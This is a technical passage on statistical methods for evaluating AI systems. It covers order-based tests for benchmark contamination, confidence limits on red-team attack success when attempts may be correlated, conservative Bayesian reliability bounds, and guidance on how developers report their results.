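Some departures from exchangeability are undetectable at any sample size. If the first attempt has a different success rate from all the others, the sequence is not exchangeable, but a single outcome is not enough to reliably show this. A particular test can also miss other departures. Ramdas and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between two failures and two successes forever. It is perfectly predictable, yet their basic e-process goes to zero, because a success follows each kind of outcome half the time.

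A test on past attempts also provides no evidence about later attempts by different people, such as the attackers who preferred type B in the previous section. To check later attempts, the evaluator needs to include some of them in the shuffle. If the old campaign had 28 successes in 1,000 attempts and a new one has 7 in 100, shuffling the outcomes between the two campaigns gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03.

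### Testing whether a model has seen a benchmark

The best-known exchangeability test in AI evaluation uses the text of benchmark items rather than their scores. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) test whether a model's training data included a benchmark. They compare the probability the model assigns to the items in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in random orders. If the items are exchangeable and the model has never seen them, the published order should be no more probable than a random one. A model that memorised the published file may assign a much higher probability to the published order.

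The basic version is a permutation test whose statistic is the log-probability of the whole benchmark. It needs many shuffles to reach a very low p-value, so Oren and colleagues also developed a version that takes less computation. They divide the benchmark into blocks of adjacent items, shuffle within each block, and use a t-test across blocks to check whether the published order has a higher log-probability than the average shuffle.

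The researchers tried the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained on data that included ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at around four copies. A model could therefore pass the test even if its training data included the benchmark once.

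#### When the published order has a meaning

A low p-value shows contamination only if the benchmark's published order is arbitrary. If neighbouring questions share a passage, the text of one helps any competent model predict the next, so even a model that was never trained on the benchmark will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Numbered items and adjacent duplicates have the same effect.

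Oren and colleagues looked for such false alarms with two control models that could not have trained on MMLU. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files on at least one control. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce five or six flagged files, so most of the 14 probably have a meaningful order. The researchers excluded the flagged files and described the combined result for the rest as heuristic evidence, not proof. They advise benchmark authors to shuffle their items before publication and to say so, which would make the items exchangeable by construction.

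Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, found what appears to be a false alarm of this kind. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the test gave a p-value of 0.002 for LLaVA-OneVision, but it also gave 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions. They attribute both results to the benchmark's grouping of questions by source slide. An auditor who knows which questions share a slide could reduce this problem by shuffling the order of the slides and the order of the questions within each slide.

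Two of their other findings held up when compared with control models. The test gave Qwen2.5-VL a p-value of 0.0005 on SLAKE-En, another medical benchmark, and gave both controls high p-values. On a public copy of a third benchmark, OmniMedVQA, the test flagged all five medical and general models but not BLIP-2.

The controls are less conclusive than this suggests. On PathVQA, a second control model, InstructBLIP, had a p-value of 1.000 even though the test flagged BLIP-2, so one control can miss an order effect that another detects. BLIP-2's own p-value on OmniMedVQA was also 1.000. For an unseen, exchangeable benchmark, a p-value that close to 1 should be as rare as one equally close to 0. Unless most shuffles tied with the published order, BLIP-2 assigned that order an unusually low probability, which suggests that the order was not arbitrary.

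#### Missed contamination

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) later tested the method on models deliberately trained on benchmarks, either in the original language or in translation. The method detected only a few of them. Order-based tests are designed to detect memory of the original file, so they can easily miss contamination in another form.

Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, compared five detection methods and found little agreement between them. All five performed poorly when a model had been fine-tuned on benchmark questions with rewritten answers. Their version of the order test gave no significant result for Llama 3 on any of 13 sets of items, and the lowest p-value was 0.11. This is weak evidence that the model was uncontaminated, because they used only 100 items from each set and 25 shuffles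 to save computing time.

Other detectors compare a model's behaviour on the suspect items with its behaviour on items it has certainly not seen. They avoid the assumption about order but need the two sets to be exchangeable with each other. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that only random assignment guarantees this exactly, not common substitutes such as using items written after the model's training or taken from another website. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detectors other than the order test. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, and one of them often wrongly indicated training because the two sets of items differed.

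Shihab and colleagues show how to judge a detector's power in advance. Let s be the share of benchmark items that the model saw in training, and d the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of independent items needed is approximately

(2.486 / (s × d))².

If the model saw 10% of the items and d is 0.5, the auditor needs about 2,470 items, more than many benchmarks contain. The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues tested its recommended sample sizes directly and found them unreliable in all nine settings, usually because the approximation behind the formula breaks down for small samples. Simulating the test gave more conservative sample sizes.

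## Safety claims when the i.i.d. model is in doubt

Evaluators often have to report a campaign's results without knowing whether its attempts are exchangeable with the attacks they want to make claims about. The most important safety claim is usually that the success rate must be low because no attack in the campaign succeeded. How low a rate the evaluator can claim depends heavily on what they assume about the dependence between attempts.

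### The rule of three

Suppose attempts succeed independently with probability p. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would produce a record without successes less than 5% of the time. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 0 successes in 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%.

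Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this problem in medicine in 1983. They stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks. A clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent prompts without a success.

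### When the 300 attempts come in families

Suppose the 300 attempts form 30 families of ten, and all attempts in a family have the same outcome. The evaluator has then seen only 30 separate outcomes, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

This limit also holds if the evaluator does not know how strongly the attempts in a family are related. The probability that all ten attempts in a family fail is at most the probability that a given one fails, which is 1 − p. If the families are independent, the probability that all 30 produce no successes is therefore at most (1 − p)^30.

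An evaluator who knows more about the families can do better:

| Assumption about attempts in the same family | 95% upper limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.3, with family rates that follow a beta distribution | 2.3% |
| Correlation of 0.3, with a few weak families and no successes possible in the rest | 3.1% |
| Unknown dependence, or complete agreement | 9.5% |

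The two middle rows have the same correlation but different limits, so the correlation alone doesn't determine the limit. Dividing 300 by the variance inflation and applying the rule of three to the result gives a third limit, 3.6%. Kaur calls this shortcut a heuristic and recommends modeling the dependence instead, for example with a beta-binomial.

Under Kaur's reporting template, evaluators estimate the correlation from the run or give an upper bound for it. They can't estimate it from a run with no successes, because every outcome is the same. They would need results from the same families on a weaker system, and would have to assume that the correlation carries over.

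The choice of unit can make a result look more impressive. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an evaluation procedure accepted a signal in a control group that should have produced none. It found no false acceptances among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-acceptance rate. Counting each component separately under different conditions gave 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper based its verdict on the 13.9% limit, which was still below the 20% tolerance set in advance.

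Kaur argues that the unit should be the whole campaign when attackers learn. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. If three such campaigns all fail, the upper limit for the chance that the next one succeeds is 63%. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 campaigns without a success, each starting afresh.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

After 200 failed attempts, the predictions in the earlier example ranged from 0.4% to 94% depending on the prior. Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same difficulty because they often expect to see no failures in testing. (A software failure corresponds to a successful attack.) *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets an assessor state only part of a prior and then takes the worst case consistent with it.

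Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. They want to know how confident they can be, after n tests without failure, that the rate is below some higher limit b. Many priors fit the stated belief. The least favourable one puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above b. Among the rates the belief allows, ε is the good rate least likely to produce a clean record, and a rate just above b is the bad rate most likely to. If tests are independent, the assessor's confidence is therefore at least

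θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For the 300 attempts, an assessor who starts out 50% sure that the success rate is at most 0.1% can end up 95% confident that it is below 1.1%. This bound is close to the one given by the rule of three, but it depends on an initial belief that others may not share.

### Doubting independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to assessors who are unsure whether tests are independent. They use a Markov chain that Klotz studied in 1973. It has two unknowns: x, the failure rate, and λ, the chance that a failure follows directly after another failure. To keep the overall rate at x, the chance of a failure after a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability of n tests without failure is then

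(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the probability of n tests without a failure reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is larger, failures cluster. At λ = 1 every test has the same result, as when a deterministic system receives the same prompt repeatedly, and the probability of no failures is 1 − x for any n.

The assessor states up to four beliefs: a lowest possible failure rate, the probability θ that the rate is at most ε, the probability that successive tests are negatively dependent, and the probability φ that they are positively dependent. Negative dependence hardly matters when no failures occur. If the assessor rules it out, and φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst case is

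θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

The last term in the denominator doesn't shrink as n grows. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. This table applies the formula to that example, with and without a 1% belief in positive dependence:

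| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% |

Confidence falls in the last column because even the good system would probably have failed by then. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it has a 0.7% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A worse system whose tests all give the same result would almost certainly pass them. A long record without failures therefore begins to suggest a problem with the tests, for example that they are all easy or that the judge misses failures.

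In another example, 100,000 tests reveal no failures. Salako and Zhao report a 99% upper limit of 4.7 in 100,000 under independence. With a 0.35% belief in positive dependence, the limit rises to 0.1, or one failure in ten. (The formula gives 0.26 if θ is 70%, the value that reproduces the first figure. Either limit is useless in practice.)

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall when they used a complete prior for the failure rate and gave each kind of dependence a 5% probability. Their target of one failure in 10,000 demands comes from a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK.

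Confidence does not collapse if there is some prior probability that the software is perfect. With a 75% probability that the failure rate is exactly zero and a 1% probability that test results are positively dependent, confidence levels off at 98.7%. A few observed failures can also help, because a mix of failures and successes rules out the possibility that every test must give the same result. After that, a long run of successes can raise confidence towards 100%, although each extra failure greatly increases the number of tests needed.

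#### When assuming independence is the cautious choice

Salako and Zhao also found that assuming independence can be conservative at first and become optimistic as successful tests accumulate. This requires different beliefs from those in the formula above, where belief in positive dependence always lowers confidence.

Suppose an assessor gives even odds to a system that never fails and one that fails 20% of the time. They think there is a 90% chance that the second system never fails twice in a row (λ = 0), perhaps because the testers alternate hard and easy tests, and a 10% chance that its tests all pass or all fail (λ = 1). After five tests without failure, they are 76.5% confident that the system never fails, compared with 75.3% if they had assumed independence. After 30, they are 92.6% confident, compared with 99.9% under independence. The likely negative dependence between failures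 makes the short clean record slightly stronger evidence of safety, but the chance that all the results agree makes the long one much weaker.

#### Applying the method to 300 attempts

The same formula shows how much a small doubt matters for a red-team campaign. The assessor is again 50% sure that the success rate is at most 0.1%:

| Belief in positive dependence | 95% upper limit after 300 failed attempts |
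|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 35% |

The jump comes near 2%, where the possibility that all 300 results agree takes up the full 5% of doubt that a 95% limit allows. Few people could say whether their belief in positive dependence is 1% or 3%, so an evaluator should not report any single row as the answer. The table is more useful as a warning that the evaluator needs evidence against complete agreement. Attempts from unrelated families provide some of this evidence, as does checking that the same attempts succeed on a system known to be vulnerable.

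Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model is simple. Each test depends directly only on the one before, and the strength of that dependence never changes, so the model can't represent a software update or an attacker who keeps improving.

### Applications to AI systems

Zhao and other researchers have since brought ideas from software reliability to language models. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace a single prior with a set of priors and report the range of conclusions. Their model treats task types within a domain as related and weights them by how often users need each one. It predicts the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. The set of priors allows for doubt about the prior, but the model still assumes that tasks are i.i.d.,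 which the researchers justify only when each task starts in a fresh session.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example of a claim that specifies the population, the unit, the severity of failure and the statistical standard. A company would accept a given version of its support chatbot for a defined group of customers only if the 95% upper limit on the chance of a serious failure in one billing conversation is below 2.5%. Meeting this standard would take 119 independent conversations with no serious failures. Zhao lists dependence between conversations among the unsolved problems.

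A developer who fixes every failure it finds may care more about kinds of failure it has not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than the limit from a standard method that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. The basic version requires tasks drawn independently from the distribution the system will face in use. Li and colleagues extend it to tasks from a different distribution and to imperfect automatic judges. An attacker who responds to the system's defences would not fit the basic model.

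*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of random variation on a fixed set of prompts. It estimates a separate failure probability for each prompt from repeated runs, and finds that one run per prompt would have made the tested systems look more reliable than they were.

### How developers and governments report uncertainty

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading models. Only one result in them included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total, and none included the information about dependence needed to interpret the rate.

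Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an older model, gave a harmful result on 4 of 328 prompts, for which Kaur calculates a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the published figures don't determine the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

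Government institutes have been more explicit about benchmarks than about red teaming. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST announced in February 2026, urges evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST applied a hierarchical model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On the one benchmark for which it published a comparison, the hierarchical model gave the narrowest intervals for performance on similar questions, but it required extra assumptions.

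The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives third-party evaluators guidance on behalf of ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. Its scope excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

NIST reported at least one successful attack against every model in its summary of the 2026 red-teaming competition. A single genuine success proves that a model is vulnerable without any assumption about exchangeability, but a claim that attacks rarely succeed requires such an assumption.

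### Comparing the possible responses

An evaluator who has recorded 300 failed attacks and doubts that they are independent has several options. The last column shows the safety claim each option could support under the stated conditions.

| Response | What it assumes | What it costs | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the interval by counting families | New families resemble the 30 tested | Many new families are needed for a tighter limit | Success rate in new families below 9.5% |
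| Fit a hierarchical model | The correlation and the shape of the variation are known | Data from a system on which some attacks succeed | Below 2.3%, with a correlation of 0.3 and beta-distributed rates |
| Use a worst-case prior | Readers accept the partial beliefs | The limit may be too high to be useful | Between 1.1% and 35% in the example above |
| Commission several independent teams | Future teams resemble those hired | Usually the most money and time | With five teams, less than a 45% chance that the next one succeeds |
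| Randomise the order | The list is fixed and the system doesn't change | Almost nothing | If the 300 were the first of 1,000 in random order, at most 8 of the 1,000 succeed |
| Restrict the claim to the tested list | The judge's verdicts are correct | No prediction about other attacks | None of the 300 attempts succeeded |

Counting families is a sensible default because it needs no estimate of the correlation. A hierarchical model can give a tighter limit, but after a run with no successes, the improvement comes entirely from outside information. An evaluator who uses one should also report the limit from counting families, so readers can see how much the model tightens it.

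Using several teams is the only method that directly measures how results vary between attackers. It is also the slowest way to reach a low limit, because each team that fails to break the system counts as only one outcome. Randomising the order takes so little effort that evaluators should do it whenever they run part of a fixed list.

An evaluator can also combine these options, for example by reporting that none of the 300 attempts succeeded, giving a limit of 9.5% for new families by the same team, and offering no number for other teams.

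#### What a clean result is worth

A tight limit can still mislead if the test would rarely have found a problem. Kaur's remedy is a *positive control*, which means running the same test on a system known to be vulnerable. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, one failure would divide those odds by only 1.5. To interpret a failed campaign, the evaluator therefore needs its success rate against acceptable systems as well as vulnerable ones.

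### A worked reporting example

Suppose a developer's red team has written 400 attack templates. An evaluator chooses 30 at random, makes ten attempts from each against version 7 of the system, and finds no successes. The report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | The team's 400 templates, with ten attempts from each against version 7 under the same settings |
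| Unit assumed exchangeable | The template, which counts as a success if any of its ten attempts succeeds |
| Grounds | Random selection from the full list, with a published random seed |
| Result | 0 of 30 templates (0 of 300 attempts) |
| 95% upper limit | 36 of the 400 templates, or 9.0% |
| Judging | Two people read all 300 responses and agreed on every verdict |
| Positive control | 22 of the same 30 templates succeeded against a version without safeguards |
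| Not covered | Templates by other teams, attackers who adapt to the system's responses, and later versions |

The limit is slightly below 9.5% because the evaluator drew the templates without replacement from a list of 400. If 37 or more of the 400 could succeed, a random sample of 30 would miss all the successful ones less than 5% of the time.

The evaluator can then write: "With 95% confidence, at most 9% of this team's 400 templates would produce a successful attack on version 7 within ten attempts." Applying the rule of three to all 300 attempts would have given a limit of 1%, but that calculation assumes the ten attempts from each template are independent. To support a 1% limit for the templates, the evaluator would have to test 180 templates without a successful attack.
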